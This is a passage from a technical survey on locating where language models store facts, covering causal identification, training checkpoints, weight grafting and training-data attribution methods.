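*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) distinguishes validation from identification. Validation means that the model did what the claim predicts. Identification also requires a reason to think that this result supports the proposed mechanism over others. That reason depends on assumptions, such as that a restored activation works through the path the model normally uses.

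A test result can favour a claim over chance without favouring it over its most serious rival, if the result is equally probable under both. Suppose a researcher gives the storage claim a probability of 20%, a subject store 20%, and a site unrelated to the fact 60%. Removal then destroys recall of "Seattle", a result with probability 0.9 under each of the first two hypotheses and 0.1 under the third. The probability of the storage claim rises to 43%, but so does that of the subject store. No number of similar results could raise the storage claim above 50%. If the model can still give the tower's height, which has probability 0.1 under the subject store and 0.9 under the other two hypotheses, the probability of the storage claim rises to 69%.

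Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate an equivalence class. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The problem also arises in practice. In small networks trained on toy tasks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several interpretations of the same circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained language models. Alternative groups were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. This is some reason to start with facts about which the model answers with high confidence.

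Lin and Liu also audited ten prominent mechanistic papers. None had a section on identification assumptions or a test designed to falsify those assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation measure as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two, and three more did so partially. The sample was small and hand-picked, with one coder, so the audit does not show how common these omissions are in the field. A follow-up with two coders covered 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions, but it adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all.

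### Controls that remove only the fact

A matched control site keeps the fact the same and changes the site. Eftekharizadeh proposes a complementary control that keeps the site and procedure the same and removes only the identity of the variable under test. The evidence for the claim is then the excess:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control intervention

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue direction had a small effect, but a larger one than erasing a random direction with the same typical geometry, so an ordinary control would have supported the claim. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction by the same procedure with the cue labels scrambled. Erasing this direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect, although it contained no information about which cue the model had seen. Copying activations from a run with the same cue shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the study's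 scale, and copying them from a run with a different cue shifted it almost as much, by 0.189.

For the Space Needle, a researcher could fit a direction that links landmarks to their cities, then fit another after shuffling the cities among the landmarks. If removing the shuffled direction harms recall of "Seattle" as much as removing the real one, the harm comes from disturbing the site or from the fitting procedure, not from losing the association. The two interventions must also be similar in size. Llama-3.2-1B passed Eftekharizadeh's test on one measure, but the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones, so the size difference alone could explain why it passed.

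A control may fail because the chosen direction missed the fact, even if the site stores it. Eftekharizadeh therefore reads a failure as "not established".

### Writing down the inference

Hu and colleagues want researchers to make each step from result to conclusion explicit. Finding that a site contains information, showing that the model uses it, and establishing what the site does with it are three separate steps. If removing a site stops the model from answering "Seattle", the site matters for that answer. To argue that the site stores the fact, the researcher has to derive a prediction that would fail if the site were a router.

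Under Lin and Liu's protocol, authors state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress the central ones, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. A removal test assumes that other layers do not take over when the site is removed. If they do, intact recall shows only that the model can recall the fact without the site, which may still have stored it.

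One objection is that all this would stifle exploratory work. Researchers often don't know which unit to look at until they have tried several, and checking five rivals for every promising neuron would be slow. Lin and Liu reply that their protocol applies only to causal claims and prescribes no particular method, though they concede that authors could fill such sections with boilerplate. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the field needs both exploratory and confirmatory research and often mistakes the first for the second. On that view, the objection applies to the search for candidate sites but not to the claim that results from it. Listing rivals takes little time and is useful even during the search, since the essay *My Research Process* names a lack of creativity about hypotheses as the main way exploration fails.

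It is more important to freeze the analysis before the final test. Eftekharizadeh allowed free revision on development data and then analysed each test set once. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had a small positive effect on the development data, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, but the effect disappeared on the test set. A researcher studying one fact has less data to hold back, but can still reserve some phrasings, comparison facts and control sites until the design is final. Until those results are in, the researcher can reasonably publish that layer 17 affects the Seattle answer, but it would be premature to say that layer 17 stores it.

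## Finding when the fact was learned and which weights changed

Training starts from random weights, which contain no facts. If layer 17 of a model holds the Seattle association, training must have put it there by changing some of the layer's weights. The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A researcher can use these to find out roughly when the model learned the fact and whether the candidate site changed at that time.

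If the weights at a proposed site stayed the same while the model was learning the fact, that is strong evidence against the claim that the fact is stored there. A change in those weights is only weak evidence for the claim, because almost every weight in a model changes at almost every step of training.

In outline, the procedure is:

1. Choose a model whose checkpoints and training data are public.
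2. Write several phrasings of the question, none of them copied from the training data.
3. Score the model's answers at every checkpoint.
4. Date the fact by a threshold chosen before seeing the scores.
5. Compare the site's weights just before and just after that date, and do the same for control sites and for facts that the model learned at other times.

Researchers can't trace when GPT-2 XL learned the Space Needle fact, because OpenAI released its finished weights without the checkpoints or the full training text. A common choice for this work is Pythia, a family of 16 models trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) introduces a suite built specifically for it. The suite's 12 models have up to a billion parameters, were trained only on Wikipedia, and come with a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps. An index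 lists the steps at which each entity was mentioned in the training text, even where the text doesn't name it, such as when it calls the Buffalo Bills only "the team".

### Choosing a threshold

Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B on each fact, using ten phrasings per question format. They averaged the probability of the right answer over the phrasings, corrected it for chance, and dated the fact to the first checkpoint where the result exceeded 0.6. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar trends. One weakness is that they scored only the first token of the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, note that "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" both begin with the token "Ant", and check the model's complete answer instead.

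Dating a fact to the first checkpoint above the threshold can be badly misleading, because recall doesn't rise smoothly. In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tested the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" on 38 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. "Tokyo" first became the top answer at step 8,000, but it wasn't the top answer for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and it ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. Dating the fact to the first checkpoint after which the answer stays above the threshold would put the date tens of thousands of steps later. By the end of training the probability of "Tokyo" was only 0.082, so a threshold of 0.6 would count the fact as never learned. It seems best to report both the first crossing and the lasting one, and to treat the time between them as the period in which the model was learning the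 fact.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, doubt that there is a clear moment of learning at all. A model may give the right answer and later lose it, or guess it from related facts. They prefer to estimate the probability of recall as a function of x, the number of times the training text stated the fact:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

Here L₀ is the error rate that training can't remove, x₀ sets the starting point, and α measures how quickly a model learns from repetition. The fit gave L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88, and the fastest-learning of the eight models had α = 0.12. For that model, the formula gives a 12% chance of a right answer with no exposures, 34% after ten and 62% after a thousand. The first figure is above zero partly because the test offers a choice of answers. The curve describes groups of facts, so a model could still learn a single fact suddenly.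 But if it learns most facts gradually over hundreds of exposures, the weights that store them also change gradually, and comparing two neighbouring checkpoints will show only part of the change.

Frequency also helps predict roughly which checkpoints to examine. Liu and colleagues traced 1,197 facts through checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. By the end, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of recalling it. In English, the model recalled about 80% of the facts by step 50,000 and gained little in the next 350,000 steps, so most of the useful checkpoints are early ones. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) also found that statistics of the training text predict when models acquire facts, including facts not used to fit the prediction.

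### What learning looks like

The clearest evidence of when a model learns a fact comes from training on invented people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) generated biographies that gave each person a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained small transformers on them from scratch. For each person they reserved some sentence templates for testing, so a model that had only memorised its training sentences would fail. They also calculated the best score a model could get from how common each birthplace is, without information about any individual. A model that beats this score must have learned something about particular people.

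Learning went through three phases. First the model picked up the overall statistics and reached the baseline. Its performance then plateaued for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It started to connect individuals with their attributes only after this plateau.

The model learned a good deal during the plateau. The team saved one model's attention patterns at various stages of training, then trained a second model from scratch while forcing it to use the saved patterns. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training, when the first model mostly attended to the kind of attribute and ignored the name, slowed learning more than untrained patterns did. Attention therefore learned to connect the name with the answer before the MLPs stored much about anyone.

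This order helps distinguish a store from a routing component. In these models, a part that changed mainly during the plateau was probably learning the route, while one that changed as recall of individuals rose is a better candidate for the store. The separation will be less clean in an ordinary language model, which has probably already learned how to recall the locations of other landmarks by the time it is trained on text about the Space Needle. The absence of an early change in a part would then do little to show whether it is the store or the routing component.

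The pattern is less clear when a model learns from natural text. Gottesman and colleagues tested their billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps, and counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly. Both learning and forgetting were more common for frequent facts. Summed over the intervals, the model forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and object had appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and learned 8% of those that had appeared together in only one to ten. It learned the largest share of facts in the last interval, when each training step changed the weights least. The peak also varied by relation, falling between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for countries and between 60,000 and 80,000 for religions.

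Some of this forgetting may be an artefact of the generous definition, because a fact near the threshold can flip if one answer changes. But Gottesman and colleagues found that facts that flipped more often were easier to override with a false statement in the prompt, so the flips are not all noise. For a storage study, it makes sense to choose a fact that the model learned once and kept.

The date when a model learned a fact can also depend on how the fact is tested. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models from four families and tested recall ("What is the cure for this disease?") separately from recognition ("Is this the cure for it?"). Recognition came before recall in every family. The training loss (the error that training minimises) could fall steadily while this gap opened and closed, so a researcher who watched only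 the loss would miss it. Elhelo and colleagues found further differences between question formats. A researcher who dates the Seattle fact by recall alone may therefore take the "before" weights from a checkpoint that already holds part of the association.

### Comparing the weights

Once we know when a model learned a fact, we can subtract its old weights from its new ones, but the largest differences are a poor guide to where the fact is stored. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after two kinds of later training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on example answers, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, left 68.5–96% unchanged, but the changes were spread over nearly every matrix.

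Suppose the weights that store a fact always change when the model learns it. If 85–94% of all weights change anyway, a change in a particular weight is only weak evidence that it stores the fact, with a likelihood ratio between 1.06 and 1.18. A matrix contains millions of weights, so at least one is practically certain to change, and the ratio for the whole matrix is about 1.

Looking for the weights that changed most may not help either. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models on factual questions, then restored the original values of the weights that had changed most. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without making the models' answers worse, and sometimes the answers improved. Many of the training questions concerned facts that the models already partly knew, so these updates may have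 had more to do with how to answer than with storing anything new. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a weight stores the fact because it changed a lot.

A better comparison asks what the change does to the fact's own key, the pattern of neuron activity that the subject produces. Write W and k for the matrix and the key at the earlier checkpoint, and W′ and k′ for the same things at the later one. The change in the matrix's output splits exactly into two parts:

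W′k′ − Wk = (W′ − W)k′ + W(k′ − k)

The first part comes from the change in the matrix, and the second from a change in the key that earlier layers deliver. If the matrix learned the fact, the first part should point towards "Seattle". If most of the movement towards "Seattle" comes from the second part, the matrix could already produce the answer, and the model learned to send it the right key. The learning should then be attributed to earlier layers, even if the matrix changed a great deal.

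In the two-fact matrix from earlier, before the model learns about the Space Needle, the matrix holds only the Rome fact and has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Afterwards it has the rows (2.2, 1.6) and (2.6, 0.8). The difference has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and reading it with the Space Needle's key gives (1, 2), the vector for Seattle. Because the two keys overlap, reading it with the Colosseum's key gives (0.6, 1.2), a weaker vector in the same direction. So a researcher should expect a specific change to have a larger effect for the right subject, and should compare that effect with the effect for many other subjects.

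Even this evidence is correlational. The OLMo checkpoints that Liu and colleagues used are at least 1,000 steps apart, and the model trains on about 4 billion tokens in that many steps. Those tokens contain many other facts, some of them probably about Seattle. The direction that represents "Seattle" can also change from one checkpoint to the next. A weight change that fits the fact well is a reason to test the site further, but it can't show that the model uses the change to answer.

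### Grafting new weights into the old model

A more direct test is to move the changed weights into the old model and see whether the fact comes with them. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, did this with fine-tuned models. The technique needs two versions of a model, one that lacks the fact and one that has it. At each token position, and for each weight matrix, the experimenter chooses which version's weights to use:

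- the original weights, if the switch for that matrix and position is off
- the fine-tuned weights, if the switch is on

An ordinary model uses the same weights at every position. The method lets the weights vary from position to position, so it can show where in the sentence the new weights matter.

The researchers fine-tuned each of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1 on 1,000 invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film. Each fact had five article-style texts and five question–answer pairs. The main set combined invented films with real actors. Two other sets, one with invented actors and one with real films whose casts were shuffled, gave similar results. To test a model, the researchers gave it a sentence that named the first actor and stopped just before the name of the second. They counted an answer as right if the second actor's name was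 among the five most probable next tokens.

They began by switching all the weights at once, varying only the position:

| Where the model used the fine-tuned weights | Recall of the invented facts |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model, in all four models |
| First actor's name only | Partial in some cases; this route seems strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | Much better in Llama 3 and Gemma than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
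| Everywhere except these two places | Near zero in all four models |
| Everywhere except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

The model can thus reach the answer by two routes. In the first, the new weights add information about the co-star while the model processes the first actor's name, and the old weights can then use it to produce the co-star's name. This resembles the enrichment step that Nief and colleagues take from earlier work on factual recall. In the second, the new weights produce the co-star's name at the last token, from a vector for the first actor that contains no new information. The near-zero result rules out a third route that uses only the remaining positions. The last token is usually needed, but GPT-2 XL is an exception. Nief and colleagues suspect that its other positions can extract the name from the enriched vector and pass it on.

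The last token in these sentences was also a word connected with the relation, such as the "in" of "stars in". To check whether the word or its position mattered, the team rewrote the test as a question ending in a different kind of word, and the last position was still the one that mattered.

Next they tried to narrow the second route to particular matrices. They needed a control, because fine-tuning teaches a model the form of the sentences as well as the facts. To build one, they used a known limitation of language models, which usually can't complete "B starred with" after learning "A starred with B". They trained the control model on each pair of actors in a single order and tested it on the reverse, so it had learned the form of the task but not the tested association. They trained the other model on both orders.

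The researchers then moved weights from the second model into the control at the last token. In Llama 3 and Gemma, the MLPs and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers together recovered most of the performance. The output matrices write the result of attention into the residual stream. The rest of the attention mechanism made little difference once both models knew the task. Moving the MLPs without the output matrices worked less well, so a claim that the fact was stored only in the MLPs would have left out part of what the model needed.

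### Why grafting is closer to the weights

Activation patching, the family of methods that includes causal tracing, replaces a vector inside the running model, including everything earlier layers added to it. Grafting changes only the weights of one component, so the vector entering that component stays the same. If the answer then appears, the difference between the old and new weights must have made it possible.

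These results still don't establish where the fact is stored. The position tests switched every layer at once, and even the narrower test covered a quarter of the model's layers. The position tests also can't identify which weights hold the fact, because a normal run uses the same weights at every position. The new weights might improve retrieval instead of adding content, which is why the control model matters so much. Nief and colleagues also report that grafted models sometimes gave most of the probability to common words such as "the", perhaps because the mixed signals made their predictions uncertain. A graft may therefore fail because the two models combine badly, even if the grafted weights contain the fact.

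It is unclear how far these results carry over to pretraining, the long first stage in which models learn most of their facts. In fine-tuning, a finished model is trained on a few similar texts about each new fact in quick succession, and it already has routes for recall. In pretraining, the routes and the facts develop together, and the model may learn a fact gradually from hundreds of scattered texts. Nief and colleagues also tested more natural material by fine-tuning Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after the model. The first name and last token together again recovered nearly all the performance, and the remaining positions recovered none. But each route was weaker on its own, and Gemma's original training data may already have included text about some of the films from before their release.

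A natural extension would be to graft weights between two pretraining checkpoints, one from before the model learned the Seattle fact and one from after. If the candidate site stores the fact, its later weights should give the earlier model the answer, and its earlier weights should remove the answer from the later model. Equally large grafts at matched control sites should do neither. The checkpoints would have to be close together, because otherwise their internal vectors may not be compatible. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a related technique that fits a whole-model update to a base model and adds it unchanged to a further-trained version. This tests whether an update still works in another checkpoint, but it can't locate a fact because the update covers the whole model.

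### When the model stops answering

Running the same test backwards means assuming that a model has lost a fact when it stops answering correctly. For example, if a model once knew that the Space Needle is in Seattle and later fails the question, we would conclude that the weights that changed in between had held the fact.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, give reason to doubt it. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, merging the changes into its weights each time. In one version of the experiment, the training data for each fact was a single statement in two fixed formats. After the twentieth fact, the model answered only 1% of the questions about the earlier ones correctly. (With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46%.)

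The team also tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence for each fact, which measures how likely the model is to produce that exact sentence. Across three runs, there were 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements later failed every test question about a fact. In these cases, the sentence kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained between the original model and the model just after it learned the fact. For instance, if learning had raised the log-probability from −40 to −10, it would still be about −19 when the model failed the questions. Of the wrong answers in these cases, 68.8% contained material from a fact the model had learned later. These results look more like interference from newer facts than erasure.

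O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. They used one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers. The facts were invented, and most contradicted what the model had already learned. Scoring a whole sentence is also a problem, because the model may still assign high probability to its wording or unusual names without linking the subject to the object. A stronger test would score only the object and compare it with the objects of other facts.

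Zucchet and colleagues scored only the attribute, and their results look more like damage to the stored facts. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps. Its attention patterns stayed stable, and a simple MLP with no attention showed much the same forgetting. Davidson and colleagues found that recognition survived further training much better than recall. After they taught a model a new answer to an old question, it gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Forgetting probably covers several processes, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one occurred.

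A model may still hold an association after it stops giving the answer, so that change is a poor dividing line between "before" and "after" weights. The safest "before" checkpoint was saved before the model read the fact, and finding it requires knowing which training texts taught the fact.

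## Tracing the fact to its training data

Data attribution estimates which training documents are responsible for something a model does. For the Seattle fact, it would produce a ranked list of documents. If the developers recorded the order of the training data, a researcher can then look up when the model read those documents and which weight updates to examine at the candidate site. The list can't show where the fact is stored, because ordinary training on a document changes every layer at once. (Some special training methods do confine chosen data to chosen weights.)

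### Influence as a retraining experiment

Suppose we train a model, then train it again from scratch without one document. The document's influence on the Seattle answer is the difference between the two models' losses on that answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to "Seattle", so if it is higher without the document, the document supported the answer.

Measuring this directly would take one training run per document. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the change from the finished model alone. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) set out the derivation in *Under the Influence*. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the documents' losses add up to zero. Taking one document away upsets this balance, and the weights shift until the remaining gradients balance again. With n training documents, removing document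 z changes the loss on query q by approximately

influence(z, q) = (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the document's loss, which lists how fast that loss changes with each weight.
- ∇L(q) is the same for the query, here the prompt about the Space Needle with the answer "Seattle".
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.
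- (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z) is the estimated shift in the weights when the document is absent.

The Hessian matters because the other documents constrain some weights more than others. In a model with two weights, if the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first as along the second, H could be diagonal with entries 10 and 1. If the document's gradient is (2, 2), removing the document shifts the weights by (0.2, 2)/n. With a query gradient of (1, 1), the influence is 2.2/n, of which 2/n comes from the second weight.

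The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the effect of leaving out one document varies with the randomness of training, and that scores for single documents may not reflect the effect of a group. If fifty pages give the tower's location, removing one may change almost nothing, while removing all fifty could prevent the model from learning the fact.

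For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns. Practical methods replace it with something simpler:

- Gradient similarity ignores curvature and measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction.
- K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from its output errors.
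- TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection. It estimates curvature from how these compressed gradients vary together, and scales them to equal length so that long passages don't dominate.

### What a document adds to a weight matrix

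Gradients also give attribution a direct link to storage. At each token t of a document, a weight matrix receives an input vector xₜ. Training then works backwards through the model and calculates an output error δₜ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove that the gradient of the whole matrix is the sum of the outer products δₜxₜᵀ over the tokens. Plain gradient descent subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a learning rate η. Training on the document therefore changes the matrix by

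ΔW = sum over tokens of vₜkₜᵀ, where kₜ = xₜ and vₜ = −ηδₜ

Each term is a rank-one key–value pair, like the entries in the two-fact memory described earlier. For the second MLP matrix, xₜ is the pattern of activity across the neurons, which Meng and colleagues call a key.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) extends this to the whole of training. A linear layer trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same output as a memory that keeps its starting weights and every pair it ever received:

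Wk = W₀k + sum over all training tokens of vₜ(kₜ·k)

The layer's output for the Space Needle's key is thus a sum of past error signals, each weighted by how closely its own key matches the Space Needle's. Every such layer has this form, so evidence that this one stores the fact has to come from the keys and values that the relevant documents added.

We can compare a document's update with a storage claim by multiplying, for each token, the match between kₜ and the claimed key by the match between vₜ and the claimed value. Adding the products over the document's tokens shows how far its update moved the site's output towards "Seattle". In the earlier example, the Space Needle's key was (1, 0) and the vector for Seattle was (1, 2). The table applies the comparison to one token from each of three invented documents.

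| Document | Key added | Value added | Key match | Value match | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page that gives the tower's location | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Page about Seattle's weather | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Page about the tower's height | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.02, −0.01) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The weather page makes "Seattle" more likely in general but hardly connects it to the tower. The page about the tower's height has the right key but adds nothing in the direction of Seattle.

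A high product is weak evidence for one layer over another. Katz and colleagues show that the error starts at the top of the model as a mixture of token vectors, and that the residual stream carries this mixture back to every MLP. At the position just before "Seattle", training therefore pushes many layers towards "Seattle" at once. The documents that taught the fact could match the claim as well at layer 16 as at layer 17. The comparison needs matched control sites, the keys of other landmarks and the vectors of other cities.

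The same analysis shows that the largest changes happen when the model gives the correct token a low probability. In the mixture, the coefficient on that token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The coefficient's magnitude is 80 times as large for a document read when p is 0.2 as for one read when p is 0.99. Gradients calculated from the finished model can therefore understate the effect of the documents that first taught it a well-known fact.

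### Why the match blurs

Developers usually train with momentum rather than plain gradient descent, so each update applies a running average of recent gradients. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes momentum as a second memory that stores gradients before they reach the weights. With a typical setting, a document's gradient has 10% of its total effect immediately, 9% at the next step, 8.1% at the one after, and so on. Each update therefore combines gradients from many batches.

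Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW also divide each weight's update by the usual size of that weight's gradients, which can change the key and the value. The location page in the table adds a matrix with rows (0.009, 0.002) and (0.018, 0.004). In the extreme case where the divisor for each entry equals the entry itself, every entry becomes 1. Reading the result with the Space Needle's key gives (1, 1). This scores 3 against the vector for Seattle and 3 against the vector for Rome, (2, 1), so the update no longer favours Seattle.

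Later training alters the change that the document made to the weights. In the standard approximation, each later step multiplies that change by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. If this shrinks the change by 1% per step, about 37% is left after 100 steps. Earlier layers also keep changing, so the subject's key may no longer match the one it had when the model was trained on the document.

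Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They left one example out of a single update, replayed the rest of training, and compared the true effect with the estimated one. For GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, estimates that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the true effects at one learning rate. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation to 0.83. The estimates were less accurate at higher learning rates and for examples followed by more training. For Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected estimates had a correlation of 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. These training runs were short, so estimating the effect of an early pretraining update is likely to be harder.

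Saving the updates during training avoids part of this problem. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) recorded compressed gradients for each example while fine-tuning a small adapter on Pythia-1B, which added 2.6% to training time. These records capture what each example contributed at the time, but not how later training changed that contribution.

Researchers can also calculate influence on a chosen site instead of on the whole model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) restrict the formula to the weights of one unit and replace the query's loss with a measure of what that unit does. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with the model's activation along an internal direction, which for our fact could be the direction for Seattle. Neither study applied its method to the storage of single facts. Both methods also require the researcher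 to choose the unit or direction, and they would return a list of top documents even if that choice were wrong.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

The most natural way to trace a fact is to search for documents that state it. Chang and colleagues tested whether these are also the documents that most affect the model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and used TrackStar to rank all the passages for each of 5,415 facts. They compared it with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

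The researchers used mean reciprocal rank to measure whether the top passages stated the fact. A fact scores 1 if the first passage states it, 0.5 if the second is the first to do so, and so on. They also measured influence by training the finished model for one extra step on a retrieved passage and recording the change in the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top ten passages.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in probability of the answer |
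|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding statements of the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had about 2.5 times the effect of BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

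For facts that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of the subject's or object's name. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. Some passages were noise, such as a podcast page returned for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

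The influence measure probably favours TrackStar, because the effect of one small training step depends on how well the passage's gradient matches the query's, and TrackStar ranks passages by a version of that match. The measure also tests a passage's effect on the finished model. If the model learned the fact from a page early in training, that page may have little effect later, so a small effect doesn't show that the page was unimportant when the model first read it. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, with TrackStar's top passages stating the fact more often.

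### How shared words mislead

A search method can score well on an attribution test simply because the right documents share words with the question. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed the factual task in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, to reduce this advantage. They chose 20 pairs of entities and, in half of the training examples whose answer was the first entity, replaced it with the second. A model might learn, for instance, that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. They added 3,000 unrelated facts and fine-tuned three models on the resulting 5,473 examples. The queries were new questions to which the model consistently gave the swapped answer, such as "Canada" for the place where Pietro Ferrero died. An attribution method had to find the training examples with the same swap.

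On this task, gradient similarity placed 49–63% of the relevant examples in its top 50, depending on the model, and BM25 placed 24–31%. The researchers also tested both methods on FTRACE, an older benchmark in which supporting passages closely resemble the question, and the ranking reversed. There BM25 found 78–87% and gradient similarity 13–26%.

In DATE-LM, no training example stated the false fact about Ferrero, so the model was applying a general swap from Italy to Canada. This limits its usefulness for our purposes, because the task tests whether a method can trace that swap rather than a single subject–relation–object association.

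In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions that always return the same value, then asked the model about them in a format that the documents teaching those functions didn't use. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, found 70% of the supporting documents when there was one per function, but 45% when there were 50. For TRAK, another gradient method, the share fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding documents that copied the question's format but described unrelated functions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

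The useful signal was concentrated in a few tokens, and averaging over the document obscured it. The team changed the loss to cancel the factor that shrinks gradients for confidently predicted tokens, and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of supporting documents found rose by 35–72 percentage points across six methods. Token-level scores can also help a storage study by suggesting which token's key and value to compare with the site. They are still estimates, because the vector at any token also carries information from earlier ones.

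### Removing documents and retraining

The most direct check is to delete the documents and retrain the model. This compares two trained models, so it doesn't depend on a gradient formula or on a person's judgement of which texts look relevant. It can also capture the joint effect of many documents that each matter little alone. A careful version would keep the starting weights and the order of the remaining data fixed, repeat the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen documents deleted, and use several random seeds.

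Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked examples per entity and retrained. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the swapped answer appeared in 1% of cases after deletions chosen by gradient similarity and in 27% after deletions chosen by BM25. On FTRACE, a gradient method called LESS found only 3.6% of the labelled passages for this model, far fewer than BM25. Yet the model got 29% of the facts right after deletions chosen by LESS, compared with 39% after deletions chosen by BM25. The comparison included no random deletions, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing generally useful examples.

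Before testing any attribution method, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted training text to establish which facts depended on it. They first trained a GPT-2-style model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and examined 3,221 facts whose subject and object occurred together at least ten times. They counted a fact as learned only if the right answer beat every other option in three phrasings, and 20.5% passed. For the learned facts, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both the subject and the object, as well as sentences that named just one if it had fewer than 30,000 mentions. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

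Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. The first model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the second model lacked 261 of these, so it retained roughly 60%. Accuracy fell less than these losses imply because the second model got some facts right that the first had gotten wrong. For example, with Warsaw removed as a competing answer, the second model could answer Prague for the Czech Republic. With a different corpus of 5.6 billion tokens, the second model lacked 52 of the roughly 113 facts the first had learned.

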